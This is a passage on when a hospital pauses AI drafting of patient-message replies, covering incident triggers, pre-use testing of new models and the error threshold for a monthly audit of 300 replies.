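Drafting should stop at once for a type of message after events such as a serious injury linked to an error in a draft, a reply containing another patient's information, or any test text reaching a patient. Drafting should also stop if the software that writes reviewer notes fails, because reviewers would take missing notes to mean nothing was wrong. A new model or a major prompt change should go through the test set for doubt before anyone uses its drafts, and a new planted-error trial should follow if the drafts look noticeably different.

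The hospital needs to set how many serious errors in a monthly audit would pause drafting. Suppose it audits 300 replies that began as drafts each month, considers a serious-error rate of 0.1% acceptable, and pauses drafting whenever an audit finds two or more serious errors. A system that meets the standard would trigger a pause by chance in about 4% of months, or about once every two years. If the true rate rose to 1%, the audit would trigger a pause in about 80% of months. If it rose only to 0.3%, the audit would trigger a pause in only about 23% of months, so the hospital should also add up the results over several months.

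During a pause, clinicians would write replies from scratch until someone found the cause. They would lose fairly little time, because most pilots found that the drafts saved little or none.
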